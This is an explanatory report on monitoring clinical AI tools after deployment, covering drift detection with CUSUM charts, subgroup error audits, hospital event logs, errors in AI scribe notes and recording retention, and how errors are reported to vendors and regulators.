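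### Detecting drift with a cumulative-sum chart

When a tool gets worse gradually, each month's results may look normal. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until the total is too large to be explained by chance. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page and adapts it to show when a model loses its calibration.

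Suppose reviewers in the example check 300 unflagged stays every month and normally find 10 missed patients. Chance alone typically shifts this count by about three. Each month the analyst subtracts 11.5 (the normal 10 plus an allowance of 1.5 for small fluctuations) from the count and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. The chart signals an alarm when the total exceeds 12.

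| Month | Missed patients found | Count minus 11.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 15 | +3.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | +1.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 15 | +3.5 | 11 |
| 6 | 16 | +4.5 | 15.5 (alarm) |

None of the six counts would be remarkable alone, but together they are strong evidence that the tool is missing more patients.

A lower limit finds drift sooner but causes more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a chart that tracked a gap in a model's performance between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. The test added artificial drift in 48 runs, each using one of three random seeds (starting numbers for a computer's random choices). At a middle setting, the chart missed the drift in 8 runs and gave 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one seed, and 7 of the 8 misses came from another. A limit that works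 well in one period or hospital may work badly in another, so a hospital should test the setting on its own past data.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch. It argues that monitoring methods should have stated rates of false alarms and misses, and should work with few reference answers, which are expensive.

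Some charts need no reference answers. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on imaging AI, estimates how often a tool should report a finding, given details such as the patient's age and sex. Its charts test whether the odds of a positive result have doubled or halved. These charts can give an early warning, but they can't show whether the tool has changed or the patients are sicker in ways the estimate does not capture.

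Analysts can also monitor the inputs, as Clalit Health Services did. It introduced its new laboratory kit in March 2023 and detected the shift in test results in the middle of the year. Noori and colleagues simulated what would have happened without a correction. After 18 months, the predicted risk of hospital admission would have changed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. The shift had little effect because the test had little influence on the model's predictions. After an alarm about inputs, analysts should therefore check the outputs before anyone retrains the model.

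### Comparing groups and finding causes

A low overall error rate can hide a group of patients for whom the tool often fails. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The model's overall error rate was 2.5%. Among the errors, the auditors noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints, for instance from Paget's disease, which deforms bones. They then labelled all such patients in the data and found an error rate of 50% in that group.

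Nobody had recorded abnormal bones as a category beforehand, so a comparison by age and sex would have missed the problem. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing three kinds of groups:

- groups by patient characteristics, such as age, sex and ethnicity
- groups that clinicians expect to be difficult, such as scans from an older machine
- groups that emerge from reading the errors themselves

Clinicians' suggestions can reveal that a model relies on the wrong feature. One model for detecting a collapsed lung had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in those without. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, and was worse at finding the undiagnosed patients who most needed it.

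The organisation also has to repeat the comparison, because performance can change unequally between groups over time. Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026) call this "fairness drift" in *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, their review of 66 publications on fairness.

Reviewers explain an individual error by reconstructing the case from the log and the patient's chart. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure modelled on the conferences at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. Reviewers classify each case by what triggered it, how the tool or its use created the risk, how care was affected and what should be done. In one example, a patient's medication history is incomplete, and the label on an outside pill bottle says to take methotrexate every day. Arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and taking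 the weekly dose daily can be fatal. The incomplete history is the trigger, and the AI creates the risk by accepting the label's wrong instructions. The recommended actions include an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug and a pharmacist's review.

Two clinicians classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence that the scheme is reliable, because the cases were prepared as illustrations and the raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. The scheme is also useful when records are incomplete. If a log is missing or nobody knows which version of the tool ran, reviewers still classify the case and record the gap as a weakness that needs correcting.

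The cause may also be a user's misunderstanding. At the Mayo Clinic, the weekly number of radiologists' responses to an algorithm that measures body composition rose suddenly because a new user had been responding to its results while trying to use those of a kidney stone algorithm. The team clarified its training materials.

If the hospital can run the tool on test cases, it can test a suspected cause of an error by changing one input and checking whether the output changes. Liu and colleagues cite a study by DeGrave and colleagues that used such tests on a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The position of the patient's shoulders and the letters that mark left and right could mislead the model.

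### Ranking the causes and acting on them

A health organisation can choose which errors to fix first by their risk, not only by how common they are. Liu and colleagues borrow a method for this from engineering, called failure modes and effects analysis. Reviewers score each failure for how often it occurs, how severe its effects are and how hard it is to notice before it does harm, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives an example with scales from 1 to 10. An unstable model scores 240 (3 × 8 × 10), largely because users would hardly ever notice its faults. A hardware failure scores only 5 (1 × 5 × 1) because it is rare and obvious.

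A hospital might rank the 40 missed patients from the larger sample in the worked example on scales from 1 to 4, as shown below. The causes and scores are invented.

| Cause | Missed patients | Evidence | Frequency × severity × difficulty of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old blood test lowered the score | 16 | Time of the sample in the inputs | 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 |
| The score stayed just below the threshold | 10 | Scores in the outputs | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |
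| A result arrived after the tool had run | 8 | Time of data retrieval, compared with the laboratory's records | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
| The tool never ran | 2 | No log entry for a patient on the admissions list | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 |
| The software silenced the alarm | 4 | Silencing status in the outputs | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |

The failure to run ranks above the silenced alarms, although it affected half as many patients, because the tool gave those patients no protection and nobody would have noticed the failure. The scores are subjective, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of safety or setting a score below which a risk is acceptable. The scores only help reviewers decide what to deal with first.

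The vendor has to fix some of these causes. Until it does, the hospital can require a clinician to check the outputs, exclude patients for whom the tool works badly, or stop using it. After the hip fracture audit, one proposal was to exclude patients with deformed thigh bones if further monitoring confirmed the problem. Exclusion only works if staff can identify these patients before the tool runs, and it may leave them with a worse service than other patients. Liu and colleagues also describe hard stops, minimum performance levels that everyone agrees on in advance. If the tool falls below one, the hospital withdraws it immediately, without debating whether the decline is serious enough.

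### What four hospitals found in their logs

Noori and colleagues tested event logging with four tools in three countries.

| Place | Tool | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warnings of circulatory and respiratory failure | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| New York (Mount Sinai) | Prediction of missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |
| San Diego | Reports on the quality of sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
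| Ho Chi Minh City | Warnings of worsening tetanus | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |

The Bern log comes from a randomised trial in which two parts of the intensive care unit have periods with and without the tool's alerts. The log covers the patients whose doctors received those alerts. In it, 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, and the predicted risk fell as blood tests aged. Among patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours, the average prediction dropped from 0.18 with a fresh laboratory result to 0.01 with one over 22 hours old.

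The fall probably occurs because the model treats a recent blood test as a sign that doctors are worried. Its developers looked for this effect before launch and found it to be minor, but their test data left out the times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing, which is when the problem occurs. Doctors order fewer tests for people who seem well, so the patients with old results were probably also different from the others, and the age of the test may not explain the whole fall. But all these patients were about to deteriorate, and a risk of 1% would have falsely reassured anyone who relied on it.

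The New York log shows how many records together can reveal a fault that affects a small group. The electronic health record company Epic built the model to predict missed appointments, using data from over 7 million appointments at two health systems between 2014 and 2017. Clinics use its predictions to decide, for example, whom to call with a reminder or when to double-book a slot. At Mount Sinai its AUROC was 0.646, so it ranked a missed appointment as higher risk than a kept one only about 65% of the time.

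The model overestimated the risk of a missed appointment for most of the day, by 5.4 to 13 percentage points. In the evening it underestimated the risk, predicting that patients would miss 31.7% of appointments when they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 2,122 records, or 0.07% of the total, so they had almost no effect on the overall figures. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments but 5.9% of appointments at other times. Noori and colleagues suggest that the model had adjusted to daytime patients and did not capture how evening patients behave. This explanation fits the data, but the log alone cannot prove it.

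Other comparisons point to more specific faults. When staff changed an appointment after booking, the predicted risk of a missed appointment rose by 10.2 percentage points but the actual rate rose by only 3.8, so the model gave too much weight to such changes. On days with severe weather, the rate of missed appointments was 5.46 percentage points higher on average, and the model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084. A clinic could act on this right away by relying less on the predictions in severe weather.

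In San Diego, the language model answered each question seven times, and on average 95.4% of the pairs of answers agreed. All pairs agreed on whether a patient was pregnant, but only 86.4% agreed on whether there was an infection, which requires interpreting free-text notes. These figures show which questions a person should check first, but not how often the answers were right, because a model can give the same wrong answer seven times.

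In a pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, a model predicted severe tetanus from the pulse signal of a sensor on the patient's finger. Alerts became more frequent as patients got worse, but stayed frequent as they recovered. A likely explanation is that the model had seen few recovering patients in training. For over 70% of the patients in the training data, researchers had stopped recording by the fifth day in hospital, before recovery. The pilot had only 15 patients, 14 of them men, so it can't show how well the tool works in general.

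### What the records cannot settle

Experts often disagree about the reference answer. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, agreement on whether a decision contained an error was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. It was 0.16 on whether the potential harm was at least moderate, and 0.04 on whether the decision was unacceptable. A single reviewer's harm ranking may therefore reflect that reviewer's judgement as much as the tool's performance.

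Judgements of alerts also change with hindsight. For one patient in Ho Chi Minh City, a clinician judged five alerts to be false or uncertain. Staff recognised the most severe stage of tetanus less than six hours after these alerts, so in hindsight the alerts were correct.

The hospital cannot resolve such disputes by collecting more records, but it can have two people review each case independently and report how the results depend on the disputed cases. In the worked example, suppose reviewers cannot agree whether 50 of the 200 correctly flagged patients were critically ill. The positive predictive value then lies between 15% and 20%, and the sensitivity between 33% and 40%.

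Treatment creates a different problem, because a useful alarm can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose that 100 of the 800 apparently false alarms in the example led to treatment that prevented critical illness. Without treatment, 600 patients would have become critically ill, and the tool would have flagged 300 of them. Its actual positive predictive value would be 30% instead of 20%, and its sensitivity 50% instead of 40%. A hospital that ignored this bias could withdraw an effective tool. The bias grows as the tool becomes more successful, according to *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

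One remedy is to look only at patients who did not get the treatment, although most of them have low predicted risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can still work if analysts compare patients with the same predicted risk and check whether their outcomes change over time. The method assumes either that the recorded information accounts for doctors' choice of whom to treat, or that any hidden differences between treated and untreated patients stay constant.

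Feng and colleagues applied their chart to a tool that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart signalled that a fixed version of the model lost calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. In simulations, excessive trust in a tool could delay detecting a decline, because if doctors treat nearly everyone the tool flags, few untreated high-risk patients are left to learn from.

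Withholding the tool's output for randomly chosen patients would give a clearer answer, but this becomes hard to justify once clinicians rely on the tool, because patients without an alert may get worse care. The best time to collect such data is therefore before launch, when the hospital can run the tool in silent mode without taking alerts away from anyone.

For the same reason, a log alone can't show that alerts help patients. In Bern, the chance of a lactate test within four hours was 74% after an alarm and 60% at comparison times in the same patients. Doctors may have ordered the tests because of the alarm, or the same deterioration may have prompted both the alarm and the test. The accompanying randomised trial can show whether alerts help, because it compares deaths and organ failure in periods with and without them.

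Small groups limit the analysis even when the reference answers are clear. Suppose 40 of the 500 critically ill patients in the example spoke a minority language and the tool flagged 12 of them, a sensitivity of 30%. This is below the overall 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%, so the difference may be due to chance. Comparing many groups also makes false findings likely. If a hospital tests 20 independent groups that do not really differ, each with a 5% risk of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a difference between groups as a preliminary finding to confirm in a larger sample.

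One such lead in the Bern log is the gap in AUROC for circulatory failure, which was 0.81 in women and 0.87 in men. When Noori and colleagues calculated the gap for successive 18-day periods, it peaked at 0.311 in early February 2026, and their CUSUM chart briefly crossed its warning level. They concluded that the peak probably reflected small numbers. The log covered only 64 women, or about 11 per period, and the first two periods were the only baseline. The gap over the whole pilot may be real, but finding out would require more patients, perhaps from several hospitals.

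## How can an AI scribe's notes be checked after the recording is deleted?

Many health organisations delete an AI scribe's recording of a visit soon after the clinician signs the note, although the recording is the best reference for checking it. Reviewers can then compare the note only with other records and people's memories, which will expose some false statements but very few omissions. To find out how often its scribe is wrong, an organisation therefore has to check a sample of notes before deleting the recordings, or keep something that makes a later check possible.

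### Where the errors come from

*A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes a scribe at the US telehealth company Included Health. OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper makes the transcript, and the language model GPT-4o turns it into a draft note.

At the first step, the microphone can miss words and the software can mishear or invent them. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation, reports on research that found 187 inventions in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets transcribed by Whisper. The researchers considered nearly 40% of the inventions harmful or concerning. In one transcript, Whisper invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". A scribe may also give no sign that the recording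 failed. *The double edged sword*, published in BJGP Life, warns that a scribe will almost always produce a summary, even if it picked up only a few lines of the consultation or none.

When drafting the note, the language model can leave out a fact, add one, change one or put one under the wrong heading. The clinician may then overlook the error or make a new one while editing. If the scribe has no direct connection to the patient record, copying and pasting the text can introduce more errors, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*.

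The signed note rarely shows whether the scribe left out something that was said or added something that didn't happen. If the note lists no allergies, perhaps nobody discussed them, or perhaps the patient described a severe reaction to penicillin and the scribe omitted it. Similarly, "chest clear" can appear in the note whether or not the doctor listened to the patient's chest.

A reviewer can catch some errors by comparing the notes with other records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", and the scribe had dropped the first word. A reviewer could still find that error years later by looking up the result. In another case in the article, a summary left out a consultant's instruction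 to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. If the instruction was only spoken, nothing in the patient's file would show that it was missing.

The clinician's memory is a poor substitute for a recording. In BJGP Life's *AI scribes memory and the future of general practice*, a GP who used a scribe for most consultations over five months in 2025 describes seeing patients for follow-up with no memory of the previous visit. The GP blames the scribe, reasoning that writing a note helps a doctor remember the patient. This is one person's experience, but if it is common, scribes weaken the memory that clinicians must rely on to check notes after the audio is deleted.

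### What a test of three commercial scribes found

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had three commercial scribes write up the same 142 consultations. They did the study at Composo and sell evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They used none of their commercial products to measure the errors, and they published their prompts and findings, but not the scribes' names or the notes.

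The study used no real patients, only 57 recordings of UK clinicians with actors, 45 simulated US outpatient visits and 40 consultations that the team wrote, 30 of them with details that scribes tend to get wrong. Two scribes received replayed audio. The third received the transcript as text and generated two versions of each note. The three scribes produced 565 notes in total, and none had access to a patient record.

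An AI model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then checked each of these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject any error they defensibly could. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, which covered roughly 265 distinct errors because several searches could find the same one.

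At least one finding remained in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The table below shows the five largest groups. Its last column is not from the study and lists what might reveal such an error after the recording and transcript are deleted.

| Error | Findings | Example | What else might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy | Earlier allergy and prescription records |
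| Invented name or sex | 93 | A man called John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman" | The patient's registration details |
| Missing diagnosis (one scribe only) | 53 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave only the advice | A plan with no stated reason, though not the diagnosis itself |
| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" became a calendar date | Usually nothing |
| Examinations that never took place | 42 | A note of a telephone call described the patient's rash as if the doctor had examined it | The booking, if it shows that the visit was by telephone |

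The rates for the three scribes were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the scribes by these rates, partly because the scribe with the lowest rate received text and so could not make transcription errors. They also point out that a scribe connected to the patient record would have less need to guess names and dates. Excluding names and dates, the overall rate falls to 24.8%.

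Two clinicians checked samples of the possible errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. One, an author of the study, judged 20 of 21 accepted errors to be real. The other, who had no part in the study, judged all 12 accepted errors to be real. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be real. Either the models were too strict or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error, and the samples cannot establish which.

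To test how much the strictness mattered, Fox and colleagues had one of the models review the candidates from 115 of the notes again, this time keeping anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Even under the strict instruction, the other company's model on its own flagged 54.8%. A hospital therefore learns little from a vendor's error rate unless it knows what the vendor counted as an error, and it can compare two scribes only if it applies the same standard to both.

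The standard also affects which errors seem most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier studies with human reviewers. The strict models accepted 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can check the transcript for a suspected fabrication, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. Of 40 rejected omissions sampled, ten had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where the next doctor might not look for it.

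All these figures describe drafts, because nobody tested which errors a doctor would correct before signing. The study also had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI scribes make records better or worse.

Two less detailed sources also report errors in scribes' notes. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) covers a report by Ontario's auditor general, who reviewed tests of government-recommended scribes on two simulated conversations. The scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of UK GPs in August 2025, 45 of the 141 who used a scribe (32%) reported errors often or always, which leaves out any errors they didn't notice.

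### Errors that patients noticed

Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, looked into AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), combines a survey of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts that people volunteered.

Several of these people had found errors that a health professional had missed. One spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary only because they worked in healthcare. The service eventually corrected the record and called the error a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, read notes in the NHS app that did not match what they had meant to say.

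Such accounts show what can go wrong but not how often, since people with a complaint are more likely to come forward. One patient told Healthwatch England that a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones, and the organisation considers it unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do. Patients also can't be relied on to catch errors. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 respondents who had an appointment in the past year were not aware that anyone had used a scribe. In many cases nobody had, but patients who don't know about a scribe have little reason to look for errors in its notes.

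In the same survey, 69% of people said they would be more comfortable with the scribe if professionals clearly committed to checking its text. Healthwatch England wants regulators to set consistent standards for how staff check summaries. It also wants services to tell patients, before the appointment, how long they keep the data and whom to contact about an error.

### Nabla and the erased recordings

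The best-known dispute over deleting recordings concerns Nabla, a French and American company whose scribe used a modified version of Whisper. Burke and Schellmann reported in October 2024 that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, and the company estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. Nabla's chief technology officer told them that the company erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". This meant nobody could compare the transcripts with what people had said. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," objected William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer.

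Nabla (2024) replied two days later that clinicians could choose to let it store the audio of a particular visit, if their employer allowed this and the patient consented. It argued that storing every recording by default would cause more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Instead, the company said, its software split each note into single facts and accepted only those for which it found proof in the transcript or the patient's other information.

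This check can catch an invented fact, but it cannot find an omission because it only examines what is in the note. It also relies on the transcript, so a misheard drug name would pass. In another post, Nabla (2024) reported running the 187 recordings that had caused errors in Whisper through its own model, which it called immune to those errors. This is useful evidence on whether Nabla's model repeats Whisper's known errors, but not on errors that only Nabla's model makes.

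Nabla also stated that in 9 million visits, users had never reported invented text as a significant issue. But users can't report errors they don't notice, and without the audio nobody else could look for them. These statements date from 2024, so a hospital considering the product should ask for the company's current retention terms in writing.

### The case for deleting recordings and the case for keeping them

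Nabla's privacy argument is persuasive. A recording of a consultation contains much more than the note, including remarks about relatives and things the patient asked the doctor to leave out. Each stored copy adds to the risk of theft or misuse. In the survey by Healthwatch England, 48% of people were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23% were when discussing domestic abuse. People who expect the recording to be kept may say less, which harms their care more directly than an error in the note.

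Most and perhaps all US institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, and many never receive the audio, according to a New England Journal of Medicine article summarised in IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025). The main reason for deletion is fear that patients' lawyers could obtain the transcripts in malpractice cases. Institutions do not publish their policies, so the article relied on conversations with colleagues and within research and legal networks.

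From a safety standpoint, the legal argument for deletion is weaker than the privacy argument. A transcript damages a hospital in court mainly when it shows that the care or the note was wrong, which the hospital needs to find out. It can also protect a doctor whom a patient wrongly accuses of not giving a warning. After deletion, each side has only its own memory and the note the doctor signed.

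*Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England's guidance covering privacy and data protection, says organisations could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary, unless they need them "to monitor the safety and accuracy of the tool". In its separate guidance on adopting scribes, NHS England tells organisations to audit notes continually and to collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A hospital can't audit its notes for omissions if it deletes every recording and transcript at sign-off, so it has good grounds to use the monitoring exception.

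Clinicians in England do not need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, but they have to tell the patient and respect a refusal. NHS England's suggested wording includes a promise to delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. A hospital that keeps some recordings for audit has to change that promise, and should establish whether it needs the patient's consent to keep them. Patients can also request a copy of a recording that still exists, and the organisation must then pause its deletion.

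### What to keep instead

A hospital doesn't have to choose between keeping every recording forever and keeping none.

| Option | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings for a few weeks | Every type of error, including misheard words | Errors that come to light after deletion |
| A random sample of recordings, with consent | Every type of error, and how often each occurs | Most individual complaints |
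| Transcripts without audio | Omissions and inventions in the draft | Errors in the transcript itself |
| Links from each sentence to its source | Statements that nothing in the conversation supports | Omissions |
| The draft alongside the signed note | What the clinician changed | Errors that the clinician overlooked |

According to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, while Microsoft keeps them for up to 90 days for its scribe, Dragon Copilot. Both should be kept long enough for patients to read their notes and complain. If a clinic letter takes three weeks to arrive, a 14-day limit means the audio and transcript will be deleted before the patient reads it. A complaint should automatically stop the deletion.

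A consented sample protects privacy better, because the hospital keeps only a few recordings and can delete each one after the review. But patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, for example because they are discussing something sensitive. The sample should include enough patients with regional accents, speech disorders or English as a second language, because NHS England warns that scribes may work less well for these groups. It also has to be fairly large. The strict review of 115 notes by Fox and colleagues could only narrow the share with an error to between 20.5% and 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish two scribes whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

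Transcripts take up less space than audio and do not contain the patient's voice, but they reveal almost as much. *Med Op-Ed*, another summary of the New England Journal of Medicine article, mentions removing identifying details to reduce the legal risk. For an error audit, the hospital should replace each name with the same substitute in both the note and the transcript instead of blanking it out. Otherwise, as Fox and colleagues point out, reviewers cannot tell whether the scribe invented a name.

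Links between the draft note and the transcript let a doctor click on a sentence to see the words it came from, and make sentences without a source easy to spot. If the hospital later deletes the transcript, the links stop working unless the software has saved the quoted words with the note. A link can also make an error look well supported. In one test consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace, but two of the AI scribes recorded the splint as fitted. A link to the word "splint" would have seemed to confirm that record.

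The simplest option is to save the scribe's draft and compare it with the signed note. The University of Oxford's *Public Workshops to develop Research into Ambient Scribes in General Practice* reports that some participants asked for this kind of "version control" so that they could see what their GP had changed. The comparison keeps no part of the conversation that wasn't already in the draft, and it records every correction as a near miss. But many edits only change the style, so somebody has to separate them from the corrections. If a draft has no edits, it may have been correct, or the clinician may not have read it.

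Tracking doctors' corrections is not enough by itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose reviewers check 200 drafts against their recordings and find errors in 60 (30%). Doctors corrected 24 of these (12% of all notes), so 36 signed notes (18%) are still wrong. The hospital then stops keeping recordings and tracks only the corrections, which fall from 12% of notes to 6%. If the scribe now makes half as many errors and doctors still catch 40% of them, 9% of signed notes are wrong. If the scribe has not changed and doctors catch only 20% of its errors, 24% of signed notes are wrong. The correction rate is the same in both cases, so the hospital needs to check a new sample of recordings from time to time to tell them apart.

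Software could also check every note against the transcript before the transcript is deleted, and keep only the result. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues summarise, language models that did this comparison were good at recognising added or altered facts but did little better than chance on missing ones. Listing the facts in the transcript first, then looking for each in the note, caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the others. Combining the two steps in one prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods missed most of the notes with omissions, so people need to review at least a sample while the recordings exist.

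## Who should be told when the tool makes an error?

The people treating the patient need to know first, because a wrong note or score stays in the chart and can mislead the next doctor. If the error did harm, the patient should be told too. To prevent a repeat, the report also has to go from the clinician to the health organisation, then to the vendor, then to the vendor's other customers, and in serious cases to a regulator, but it can stall at any of these steps.

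### From the clinician to the vendor

Many errors never reach the people who could act on them. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, published a survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. About 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to show how common errors are, but over a third of respondents could not say whether they had seen one, even though most were responsible for safety.

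Clinicians are more likely to report a problem if it takes little effort. In TechNation, a magazine for people who maintain medical equipment, ECRI recommends a form with few required fields and room for a free-text description. Staff should have to report a problem only once, and the system should send the report to everyone who needs it. For an AI tool, the clinician could enter the patient, the tool and what looked wrong. The safety team can get the tool's version and inputs from the event log.

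Some clinicians will also hesitate to report an error because they may have to admit they missed it. A doctor who reports that a scribe invented an allergy, for example, may have signed the note without noticing. According to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List*, ECRI recommends a just culture, in which staff can speak up about AI problems, and wants health systems to investigate what they report.

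The safety team should save the evidence before it does anything else, since a scribe's recording may be gone within two weeks. Its report to the vendor should then cover:

- the tool, its version, and the identifiers and times of the runs in question
- what the tool showed, what it should have shown, and how the hospital knows
- what staff saw and did, and what happened to the patient
- whether the same thing has happened before, and how many runs the hospital checked to find out

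An error report should separate observations from suspected causes. In the invented case, the patient's deterioration score raised an alarm at 02:10, although a nurse thought he had looked unwell since midnight. The hospital can state as fact that the runs at 00:10 and 01:10 raised no alarm and used a lactate result from the previous afternoon. Until someone tests it, the hospital can only suspect that the old result kept the score down. The report does not need the patient's name, because the vendor can find the case from the run identifiers.

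### What the vendor should send back

The vendor's reply should give the cause, the versions and other sites affected, the correction and its date. The replies below are invented.

| The hospital needs | A reply of little use | A useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Unusual patient data" | The model gives a lactate result the same weight whatever its age. Without the old result, the score at 01:10 rises from 26% to 33%, above the alarm threshold |
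| Versions affected | "Some older versions" | 4.0 to 4.2.1 |
| Other sites affected | "We have had no other reports" | 31 of 58 hospitals run these versions, and the logs of 26 show the same pattern |
| Correction | "A future release will address this" | Version 4.2.2 ignores lactate results over six hours old. Until then, the screen will show the age of the result |
| Date | "As soon as possible" | Test version on 20 April, general release on 11 May |

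A vendor's statement that it has "had no other reports" may be true but misleading, because the vendor may not have looked for the fault elsewhere. If the vendor can't find a cause, it should say so and list what it tested, so that the hospital knows the case is still open.

In the US, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires the manufacturer of a medical device to investigate each reportable event and evaluate its cause. The manufacturer must also obtain any information missing from a hospital's report, or explain why it couldn't. It must report these findings to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the rule does not require it to send them to the hospital. A hospital that wants the findings should have the contract require the manufacturer to share them.

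If the fault lies in an upstream provider's model, the vendor has to pass the report on to that provider. Other vendors may use the same model, and their customers will not learn of the fault unless the provider warns those vendors or somebody finds it again.

### Why one report matters to every site

A vendor that receives error reports from many hospitals can see a pattern that no single hospital could. Suppose a fault in a scan-reading tool causes a noticeable error once every two years at each of the 60 hospitals using the same version. In any three months, a given hospital has only about a 12% chance of seeing a case, and when it does see one, it will probably blame bad luck or the radiologist. Across all 60 hospitals there are about 30 cases a year. Even if only one in ten is reported to the vendor, the vendor receives three reports a year and can see that they are alike.

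A fault may affect only some of the sites running the same version, because it may appear only with a certain scanner, alarm threshold or group of patients. The vendor should therefore tell all customers on the affected version which conditions trigger the fault, so that each can search its own event log for them. It should do this before the correction is ready, so that hospitals can have a clinician check the outputs in the meantime.

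Near misses belong in the same system. If doctors catch nine of every ten wrong doses in an AI scribe's drafts, a hospital that reports only the doses that reached patients reports a tenth of the errors, and only after someone was at risk. Near-miss reports also show what stopped the error. If a pharmacist caught the wrong dose, the same draft could harm a patient at a clinic that has no pharmacist.

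Vendors have reasons to keep quiet, since a warning can drive away customers or support a lawsuit, and hospitals also fear lawsuits. US device rules are meant to reduce this fear by providing that a report is not an admission that the device caused the event.

### Legal duties to report incidents

Companies and hospitals have a legal duty to report some errors if the tool is a medical device. The duty falls mainly on the manufacturer, which for a third-party AI tool is often the vendor. In the US, Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the rules for manufacturers and for "device user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres but not doctors' offices. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation sets the duties. Great Britain has had reporting deadlines very similar to the EU's since June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows the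 EU rules.

| Who must report | Event | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US user facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| US user facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Manufacturer, US | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
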